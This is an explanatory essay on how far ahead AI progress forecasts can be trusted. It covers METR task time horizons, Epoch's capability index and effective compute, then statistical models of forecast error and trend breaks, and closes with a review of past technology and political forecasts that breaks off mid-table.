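# How far ahead AI progress forecasts can be trusted when the drivers of progress change

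## What AI forecasts assume, and what makes a forecast horizon trustworthy

AI forecasters estimate how capable AI will be at a given date, or when it will pass a given milestone. They poll experts, run prediction markets and model the supply of computing hardware, but most of their forecasts rely in some way on extrapolating trends. They measure how fast AI systems have been improving and assume that rate will continue, so the forecast is only as reliable as that assumption.

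*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs. Between 2019 and early 2025, the task length at which the best systems succeeded half the time doubled about every 207 days, and it reached 110 minutes with OpenAI's model o3. Reaching 167 hours, a month of human work, would take another six and a half doublings. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a forecast of mid-2029. But the doubling time among 2024 models alone was nearer 143 days, and extending a line through the 2024 and 2025 results gave 2027. METR's summary of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put the gap between the two dates at about two and a half years.

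The faster rate was based on only seven frontier models, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in it, but recent models may be a better guide to the near future than models from 2019. They also tested how far the date moved when they randomly perturbed the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. For the long trend, this gave an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval left out any future change in the trend and any gap between test tasks and real work, and they said these two omissions made up most of their uncertainty.

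### What forecasters predict

The simplest target to forecast is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. Scores make poor long-range targets because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum (the benchmark "saturates"), so scores don't show progress at either end. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein described the old workaround as comparing the easy tests of 2017 with the hard ones of 2025 and judging the difference qualitatively.

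METR's replacement is the task time horizon, the human working time of tasks an AI completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. METR hires skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, runs each AI on the same set, and fits the curve

p(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task, β sets the steepness, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% task time horizon. The tasks range from picking out the file likely to hold a password (seconds), through writing a short script to process a table (minutes), to repairing a neural network with scrambled internals (about eight hours). The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents work at several times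 human speed on the tasks they complete. An AI with a two-hour horizon can also be much more likely to succeed on some two-hour tasks than on others. GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks in that range, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines benchmarks instead. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks and jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, using the scores of models that took several of the same tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The same gain in capability can raise scores by very different amounts on different benchmarks. As a model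 moves from 140 to 150 points, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the WeirdML benchmark and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, though Epoch AI rates the two as equally difficult.

Task time horizons grow by multiplication, while the ECI grows by addition. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor in every equal period grows exponentially and forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If its doubling time is *d*, it takes *d* · log₂(*x*₁/*x*₀) to grow from *x*₀ to *x*₁, so an error of one third in *d* makes the forecast wait wrong by one third. A steady rise in the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the task time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb of five ECI points per doubling of the horizon at 80% success.

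Pretraining loss is tied more directly to how a model is trained. A language model first learns by predicting text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Loss has fallen along regular curves as training has grown, which makes it attractive to extrapolate. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research institute RAND, points out that it is unclear what a given drop in loss means for general ability.

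The forecasts that attract the most attention give dates for milestones, such as the full automation of AI research or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues use AGI to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They distinguish when such a system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

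### The drivers behind the trends

A driver is something whose growth causes AI progress: computing power ("compute"), data, better algorithms, research effort. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms and data work differently, by letting a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers combine the two in one quantity:

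effective compute = compute efficiency × training compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early definition of effective compute, based on how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. It estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million over that period. Effective compute is the product of compute and efficiency, so their growth factors multiply. If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

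Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, linked this to capability with a simple equation:

*C* = *k* · log *F* + *b*

*C* is a model's capability on the paper's own scale, where the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is a little over half a unit. *F* is training compute, *b* is the quality of the algorithms, and *k* is the returns to scale, or how much capability rises each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. The paper's central estimates were 0.168 for *k* and a rise in *b* of about 0.30 a year. Fivefold annual growth in compute then adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year, for a total of 0.57. The measured rate at the frontier was 0.55. This match doesn't test the equation, because *b* is whatever compute leaves unexplained, but separating the two contributions makes it possible to estimate the effect of a change in a driver.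 If compute growth fell from fivefold to twofold a year, its contribution would drop to 0.12 and total progress to about 0.41 units a year, more than a quarter slower. Nobody could have predicted that slowdown from the earlier capability scores.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that it falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that it halved every eight months, or just under threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and attributes much of the gain to better data rather than better algorithms.

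A deeper difficulty is that the two factors may not be separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the efficiency gain as a function *f*(*C*) of the compute *C* (here compute, not capability). A new method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match the old method's performance at *C*. If *f* rises with scale, algorithms appear to improve as compute grows, even when nobody has invented anything. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and ten for a very large one. A slowdown in compute would then also slow measured algorithmic progress, and the figure of 0.41 above would be too high. Measured efficiency also depends on the performance level chosen, because researchers measure it against a specific model performance, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes. The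 identity is still useful for accounting, and *GATE* uses it for that purpose.

If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, progress leads to faster progress, a loop known as research feedback. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

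### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios

The term "AI forecast" is used for three different things. The most common is a short-range forecast that assumes conditions persist and estimates where a quantity will be if the present rate continues. Ho and colleagues made one when they extended their rate of 0.55 units a year to October 2028, and they called it naive because it took no account of the drivers of progress. Noisy data or a badly estimated rate can make such a forecast wrong even when conditions stay the same. It also can't account for a change in conditions, because extrapolation, as Sarma and colleagues put it, "assumes continuity".

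A conditional forecast applies only if a stated condition holds, for example that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Decision-makers often need this kind of forecast, and Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask how timelines shift under different investment or diplomatic choices. If the condition is never met, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. If it is met and the outcome still differs from the forecast, the forecaster misjudged how the condition affects the outcome.

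METR's date for when AI could do month-long tasks is conditional. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (mid-2031 in another passage), assuming that the trend continued and that results on test tasks carried over to real ones. The interval is far too narrow for an unconditional forecast.

An exploratory scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. It is meant to show what people should prepare for. Sarma and colleagues compare it with defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. A scenario fails if its parts do not fit together, if it leaves out the development that ends up mattering, or if readers take it for a prediction. Readers could easily take *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid automation in AI research, for a prediction because it included numerical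 projections. Naam compared those projections with data from inside AI companies and found the projected task lengths more than a hundred times too long. This is strong evidence against the projections, but much weaker evidence about whether the scenario was worth preparing for.

### The trustworthy horizon

*The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) defines a forecast horizon as the distance, in time or some other dimension, at which the quality of a forecast falls below a chosen threshold. For AI, a workable definition of the trustworthy horizon is the longest lead time at which a forecast is still calibrated and still beats a naive guess. Lead time is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about.

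Forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as predicted, so events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many settled forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of these among the field's main weaknesses. A forecaster can also be calibrated by being vague. Someone who predicts that AGI will arrive between next year and 2300 may be perfectly calibrated, but the prediction isn't useful. Forecasts should therefore also be compared with a naive guess that is hard to beat. Almost any forecast of a rising trend in AI will beat "no change", whereas "next year's gain will equal last year's" is much harder to beat.

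Trust can run out in three ways.

- **Noise accumulates.** Some years bring larger gains than others for no lasting reason, and each surplus or shortfall carries over into the next year's starting point. Measurement error comes on top. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated a task time horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported. Those limits are nearly four doublings apart.
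- **The forecaster misjudged the rate.** This error grows with lead time, as in the case of the month-long tasks. It can come from the measuring instrument alone. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision of the task set after which the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, on a largely overlapping set of models.
- **A driver changes.** The result is a break, a lasting change in the rate or level of a trend, as opposed to noise around it. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and colleagues found that a forecaster extrapolating from the start of that month would have come out slightly too low over the following year.

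Breaks are hard to tell from noise while they are happening. Ho and colleagues' detection method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average when tested on simulated data with no acceleration. More measurement helps forecasters distinguish breaks from noise and correct a misjudged rate. It does little to help them anticipate a change in a driver, because past scores contain no trace of a change that hasn't happened yet, so they have to watch the driver itself. Forecast horizons can also lengthen. Petchey and colleagues note that weather forecasts reach further ahead than they did decades ago because of more computing power and better methods.

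A forecast horizon applies to a particular quantity, not to AI as a whole. Naam calculates that, on real work inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools) and nine minutes at Google. Estimates that start from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and the OpenAI figure has also grown more slowly than those estimates imply. The same extrapolation could therefore stay accurate for METR's test tasks long after it had stopped being accurate for office work. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, so forecasters can already count much of the computing capacity that will be running in 2028, though they can't work out from this when AI research will be fully automated.

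## Statistical theory: how forecast error grows with time and after a break

Noise, a misjudged growth rate and a change in a driver all make a trend forecast less accurate as the lead time grows, but at different speeds. Statisticians can calculate those speeds for a simple model of a growing quantity, and economists have compared similar results with decades of failed forecasts. Most of this work concerns the costs of goods and national economies, but the arithmetic applies to anything that grows by multiplication, including task time horizons.

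### Noise and a misjudged rate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how the costs of technologies fall. They modelled the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

*y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and *n*ₜ is that year's random surprise (the noise), with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In this random walk model, one year's surprise shifts the cost in every later year. The more common method fits a straight line through all the data and treats surprises as brief departures from it. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short lead times.

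To make a forecast, they averaged the last *m* yearly changes and extended that rate from the latest value. After τ years the forecast is wrong by

τ × (true rate − estimated rate) + the sum of τ yearly surprises

and the expected square of this error is

σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ inside the brackets comes from noise. The yearly surprises are independent, so they partly cancel, and their variances add up to τσ² after τ years. The τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the rate. The forecaster estimates the rate by averaging *m* noisy changes, which gives the estimate a variance of σ²/*m*. The forecast repeats the same error every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ²σ²/*m*.

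Kwa and colleagues had about six years of data on task time horizons, which corresponds to *m* = 6. At a lead time of two years, noise contributes 2σ² and the misjudged rate 0.67σ², for a total of 2.67σ². At six years each contributes 6σ², for a total of 12σ². The two contributions are equal when the lead time equals the length of the record. At longer lead times the misjudged rate contributes more than noise, with 24σ² against 12σ² at 12 years. Doubling the record to 12 years reduces the total at a six-year lead time only from 12σ² to 9σ², and even perfect knowledge of the rate would leave 6σ².

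Testing more often doesn't help much either. The average of *m* successive changes is the total change divided by *m*, so it depends only on the first and last values. More frequent tests can reduce measurement error, but estimating the rate of a random walk more precisely requires data covering more years.

A forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same short record. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's *t*, which has wider tails. With six yearly changes, a 95% interval extends 2.57 estimated standard deviations of the forecast error on each side instead of 1.96.

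Dividing an error in level by the yearly rate of progress gives the rough error in dates. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also noisier, with σ close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate. For a fast technology, then, one year's noise is worth about nine months of progress. With six years of data, a forecast date two years away would typically be off by about 1.2 years, and one six years away by about 2.6 years. This is only a rough guide for AI, because a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold each year, while the fastest technology in their data, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year.

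### How the formula fared on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. The other 53 included milk, polystyrene, transistors, solar panels and hard disks, and more than half were chemicals. For each technology, they took a past year as the starting point, estimated the rate of cost change from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast every later year on record. This method, called hindcasting, gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 had lead times of 20 years or less. They divided each error by the technology's estimated noise so that they could pool the results.

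The squared errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicted, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to correlated noise, in which better-than-average years tend to follow one another, so surprises cancel less than independent ones would. They let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's surprise, and θ = 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all lead times. With six years of data, this correction raises the expected squared error from 2.67σ² to 3.8σ² two years ahead and from 12σ² to 20σ² six years ahead.

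However, they chose 0.63 because it fitted the forecast errors. When they estimated θ from the cost records themselves, the average was only about 0.25, which a statistical test rejected as too low to explain the errors. The higher figure may therefore also reflect other effects, such as occasional changes in the rate of progress.

Other results suggest that rates were fairly stable. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell as they lengthened the record from four years to 16, which would not happen if old data were misleading. They found evidence of bias only at lead times beyond 11 years, where progress was a little slower than forecast. They accepted that trends sometimes break, and their measured errors include the effects of breaks, but they concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

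From 33 years of data, in which the cost of solar panels fell about 10% a year, they forecast a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The forecast interval was wide, but it could still help someone choose between energy technologies.

Farmer and Lafond selected technologies that were improving, judging each by its complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that improved for a few years and then stalled was less likely to enter the sample, so the true error for a promising young technology is probably larger than they estimated.

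Adding a driver to the model did not make forecasts much more accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares these forecasts with ones based on Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Tracking a driver improves a forecast only if the driver explains errors the forecast would otherwise make, and cumulative production explained little of that error.

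### When a forecast stops beating a naive one

A forecast can have a known error and still be no better than a simple guess. Galbraith (1999), in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, defined the content horizon as the lead time beyond which a model's forecast adds nothing to the long-run average of the series. The measure behind it is

*C*(τ) = 1 − (model's mean squared error at τ) / (mean squared error of the average at τ)

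A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than predicting the average scores 0. The content horizon is the lead time at which the score falls to 0.

Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, estimated content horizons from US and Canadian data for 1969 to 2004. Real GDP growth had a horizon of only one or two quarters, while inflation forecasts still had some value at 36 months, the longest lead time tested. The forecast horizons used in published studies barely reflected such differences. The median study of US GDP forecast up to eight quarters ahead, and one forecast up to 40. Galbraith and Tkacz warned that their result might overstate how far ahead inflation can be forecast, because a series whose average has shifted looks more predictable than it is.

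The definition requires a stable average, which AI capability doesn't have because it keeps rising. One can instead apply it to the growth rate, by measuring how far ahead recent growth predicts later growth better than the long-run average growth rate does. Forecasts of the level of capability must be compared with a different naive rule, such as "no change".

Under the random walk, a forecast of no change has an expected squared error of σ²τ + μ²τ², while the trend forecast has σ²τ + σ²τ²/*m*. The noise term is the same in both, and the other terms both grow with τ². The trend forecast therefore has the smaller expected error at every lead time if μ is larger than σ/√*m*, and at none if it is smaller. For solar panels, where μ is 0.10 and σ is 0.15, three years of data are enough to meet this condition.

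The harder rule, that each coming year's gain will equal last year's, sets *m* to 1. Its squared error is 6σ² at two years and 42σ² at six, compared with 2.67σ² and 12σ² for a six-year average. If the underlying rate never changed, a trend forecast with accurate error bars would become less precise at longer horizons, but it would stay calibrated and keep beating both rules, so it could be trusted at any horizon. In practice, the trustworthy horizon is limited because rates change.

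### Why forecasts fail

Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, tried to explain why economists had repeatedly missed events such as the British recession of the early 1990s. They defined forecast failure as forecasts significantly less accurate than expected from the model's fit to past data or its earlier record. Large errors on a volatile series don't count if the forecaster had allowed for them.

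This definition excludes many common flaws in models, such as omitting relevant variables, estimating effects imprecisely or including too many variables. As long as the economy behaves as before, a model with these flaws makes errors of about the same size in the future as in the past, so the forecaster already knows how inaccurate it is. Clements and Hendry found that the main cause of serious failures was a location shift, a change in the average value of the quantity being forecast that the model does not include. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) showed algebraically that after such a shift, even a model that was exactly right beforehand keeps missing in the same direction until the forecaster changes its estimate of the average.

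Clements and Hendry's simulation of a two-variable economy shows how much the kind of change matters. They changed all the intercepts and feedback effects by 30 to 100 standard deviations of the noise while holding the long-run averages fixed, and the resulting series looked almost the same as before. When they shifted only the averages, by three standard deviations, the series moved abruptly to a new level.

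A real-world example is a model of M1, a measure of cash and money in current accounts in Britain. Its equation had held steady for almost a decade. In 1984 a change in the law led banks to pay interest on current accounts, which gave people more reason to keep money in them. The model had no variable for that interest rate, and it forecast that real (inflation-adjusted) M1 would fall during what turned out to be its fastest rise on record. Almost all the outcomes lay outside the model's 95% intervals.

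No test on the earlier data could have exposed the problem, because the interest rate had always been zero. Hendry and Doornik (1997) made the general point that forecast failure depends on events in the forecast period, which past data can't reveal. A close fit to past AI results is therefore weak evidence that a trend will continue. Standard intervals are also too narrow because they leave out the chance of a shift, as Kwa and colleagues' interval did.

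This is compatible with Farmer and Lafond's more optimistic conclusion about breaks, because the two pairs of researchers asked different questions. Farmer and Lafond measured average errors over thousands of forecasts, while Clements and Hendry looked for the cause of the worst ones. Breaks can cause most of the worst errors even if they are too rare to account for most of the average error.

### What a break does to a trend

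For a quantity that grows exponentially, the most important average is its average growth rate. Suppose a task time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and the doubling time falls to 3.5 months just after someone makes a forecast. The forecaster expects 12/7 = 1.7 doublings in the first year, but the horizon doubles 3.4 times, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2^1.7, or 3.3. After three years the gap is 5.1 doublings, and the forecast is too low by a factor of about 35.

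The error in dates is much smaller. A milestone expected in three years arrives after 18 months. If the doubling time had lengthened to 14 months instead, the forecast would have been only about six times too high after three years, but the milestone would have taken six years to arrive. Speed-ups cause larger errors in level than slowdowns do, but smaller errors in dates, so a forecaster's apparent accuracy depends partly on whether levels or dates are scored.

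Nobody knows when the next break will come, but forecasters can assign it a hazard, the probability per year that the trend breaks if it hasn't already. At a hazard of 20% a year, the trend has a 64% chance (0.8²) of lasting two years and a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of lasting five. A break becomes more likely than not after about three years. At 10% a year, the trend has a 59% chance of lasting five years. These hazards are illustrative, and a real estimate would have to come from the history of AI trends and evidence about their drivers.

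Breaks can also make a forecast interval contain the outcome less often than it should. If an 80% interval is correct as long as the trend holds, but every break pushes the outcome outside it, then with a 20% annual hazard the interval would contain the outcome only 51% of the time at two years and 26% at five. This is a worst case, because a small or late break can leave the outcome inside the interval.

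A milder assumption is that breaks vary in size. Suppose the growth rate has a 20% chance of changing at the start of each year, up or down, by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the same as that of an ordinary year's noise. The error from an early break has more time to build up than the error from a late one, and the expected squared error from breaks grows roughly with the cube of the lead time. The table gives each source's contribution to the expected squared error, in units of σ², for a forecaster with six years of data.

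| Lead time | Noise | Misjudged rate | Later breaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 years | 4.0 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 12.7 |
| 6 years | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| 10 years | 10.0 | 16.7 | 77.0 | 103.7 |

On these assumptions, noise is the largest source of error in a forecast one or two years ahead. By four years, breaks cause more error than either of the other two sources, and by six years they cause more than the other two combined.

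Farmer and Lafond's data give reason to doubt that breaks were this frequent in most technologies. Breaks at the table's rate would have made squared forecast errors at 20 years several times larger than those they found, and they saw no clear sign that errors grew faster than their formula allowed. Anyone who applies a 20% hazard to AI therefore needs a reason to think AI is less stable than chemicals or transistors were. Possible reasons are fast-changing drivers, research feedback and the breaks already visible in AI data.

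### Adapting after a break

After a break, a statistical method can stop the forecaster from repeating the same error for years. Castle and colleagues compare such methods to insurance, because they reduce forecast errors after a break but make forecasts somewhat less accurate when nothing has changed.

The simplest is to estimate the rate from recent data only. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, gave a formula for the trade-off. If the rate changed by δ some *b* years ago and the forecaster averages the last *m* years, where *m* is at least *b*, the expected squared error in the estimated rate is

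σ²/*m* + δ²((*m* − *b*)/*m*)²

A longer window reduces the noise term but includes more data from before the break. Suppose the break came two years ago. Using only those two years gives σ²/2, and using six years gives σ²/6 + 0.44δ². The six-year window is better when δ is below 0.87σ, so a forecaster should ignore a small break even after noticing it. When δ is 0.87σ, the two windows are equally good, and a three-year window is better than both. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) showed in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that including some data from before a break can also be the best choice in regression models.

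Halving the doubling time from seven months to 3.5 is a much larger change, adding 1.19 a year to the growth rate in natural logarithms. If AI progress were as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's relation implies, σ would be about 0.92, and a forecaster who knew the date of the break would do better to discard the data from before it.

Forecasters usually know neither the date nor the size of a break. Pesaran and Pick therefore made the same forecast from many windows of past data, short and long, and averaged the results. They calculated that, for forecasts one step ahead from 100 observations with no break, averaging raised the squared error by about 1% of the noise variance compared with using all the data. After a break of one standard deviation, it lowered the squared error by between a fifth and two fifths of that variance. They also simulated the alternative of estimating the break's date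 with a statistical test and using only later data. Averaging did better than this for breaks of up to three quarters of a standard deviation and worse for breaks of a full one.

They then tried the methods on weekly returns for 20 stock-index futures. Averaging was significantly more accurate than the estimated-break method in 40% to 45% of the series and significantly less accurate in none. AI forecasters have far fewer observations and look many steps ahead. At a lead time of τ years, the squared error in the rate is multiplied by τ², so both the gains and the losses in accuracy are larger for them.

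Intercept correction is a third method, common among economic forecasters. The forecaster adds the model's latest error to its next forecast, so if the last forecast was 5% too low, they raise the next one by 5%. This removes most of the bias after a lasting shift. But if the latest error was noise, the correction carries it into the next forecast. Castle and colleagues note that many forecasts have failed despite such corrections.

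Farmer and Lafond's method already corrects the level, since each forecast starts from the latest value. Correcting the growth rate in the same way means assuming that last year's gain will repeat. If nothing has changed, this assumption raises the squared error at two years from 2.67σ² to 6σ². If the rate changed a year ago, the assumption is better only when the change was larger than about 1.1σ.

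Lead time also affects which method forecasts best. Clements and Hendry describe a comparison by Eitrheim, Husebø and Nymoen (1999) between the Norwegian central bank's model and simpler rules, one of which carried the latest change forward. Over a single period of 12 quarters, the bank's model did best and that rule did worst. When the period was split into three, with fresh forecasts made at the start of each part, the rule did best. Frequent restarts gave it more chances to benefit from a recent shift, and short lead times kept its noise from building up.

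### What revisions show about uncertainty

It can take years to find out whether a forecast was right, but researchers can test revisions to it as soon as forecasters make them. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Successive revisions to an efficient forecast of the same event are unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year already has a reason to move it now. Nordhaus and Durlauf likewise showed in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* that a rational forecaster's adjustments should fluctuate randomly.

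Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, revisions were positively correlated, so upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions. The forecasters reacted to news too slowly, and a reader could have improved their forecasts by making each revision larger.

The test needs many revisions. If upward and downward moves are equally likely, four revisions will all go the same way by chance one time in eight. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling revisions across different events when there are only a few for each. Pooling could help with AI timelines, because each forecaster has published only a few revisions, but it helps less when the same news moves all the forecasts.

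The size of revisions matters as well as their direction. For an efficient forecast of the mean, the initial variance equals the expected sum of the squared revisions plus the expected remaining variance. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a mean date of 2035 with a standard deviation of two years, and so a variance of four. Over the next three years, the forecaster moves the date three years earlier, one year later and two years earlier. The squared revisions add up to 14, which suggests that the initial standard deviation should have been at least 3.7 years. One such sequence could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose revisions are regularly this large has been stating intervals that are too narrow.

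The rule does not hold for median dates, which many AI forecasts give. If a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, its median date is 6.6 years away. Each year it fails to arrive, the median moves a year later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. The probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed date is safer to test, because an efficient forecaster's probability has no predictable drift. A probability of 30% has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the squared revisions should add up to 0.21 on average by the time the question is settled. A single move from 30% to 60% adds 0.09. A forecaster whose totals are regularly much higher than the variance is overreacting to news.

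## The record of past technology and AI forecasts

Farmer and Lafond made mechanical forecasts from old data and measured the errors. Other researchers have scored forecasts that people published, sometimes decades earlier. Their results differ widely, mostly because they chose different forecasts and used different standards for counting them as correct.

### Long-range technology forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) studied forecasts that gave a year for an event. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of that year, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time and longer ones 14%, according to the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies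 for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018).

This rule allows a five-year forecast to miss by a year and a half and a 20-year forecast by six years. If errors in dates grew in proportion to lead time, as they do when a forecaster misjudges a steady rate, the success rate would stay the same. The drop to 14% means that errors grew faster than lead time, or that more of the distant events never happened. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen.

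Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found no decline in success rate with lead time. Mullins, who co-wrote the earlier study, applied the same 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more. The new sample came from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from population to space technology. Mullins's team could verify 435 of the 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. The broader range of subjects doesn't explain the difference from the earlier study, because the technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 14% for the earlier study's long-range technology forecasts.

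Mullins also compared methods and found that forecasts that extrapolated quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time, against 16% for those that relied on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, and the success rates of the three reports that extrapolated trends ranged from 20% to 68%. With so few reports, the effect of the method is hard to separate from the effects of the subject and the authors.

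Kott and Perconti reported much higher accuracy. They collected 81 forecasts about military technology in the year 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel and a magazine article. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for partly correct forecasts. A technology counted as existing if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

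Part of the gap between 76% and 14% comes from this scoring rule. A forecast for 2020 counted as correct even if the technology arrived in 2002, so forecasters weren't penalized for predicting dates that were much too late. Kott and Perconti also didn't compare the forecasts with a naive one, such as a guess that weapons already under development in the 1990s would be finished by 2020. Without that comparison, the 76% could reflect either skill or easy questions.

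Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had found a similar difference in 100 forecasts made in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. Albright attributed this to the sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing already had in 1967. These results give some support for extrapolating trends in computing, although it is easier to predict that a technology will exist by a certain year than how capable it will be.

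### Political forecasts with probabilities

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) could test calibration because its forecasters had given probabilities. The forecasters, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

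They scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. They compared the results with a base-rate forecast, which gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of countries that actually changed. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

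| Lead time | Nuclear status: experts | Nuclear status: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

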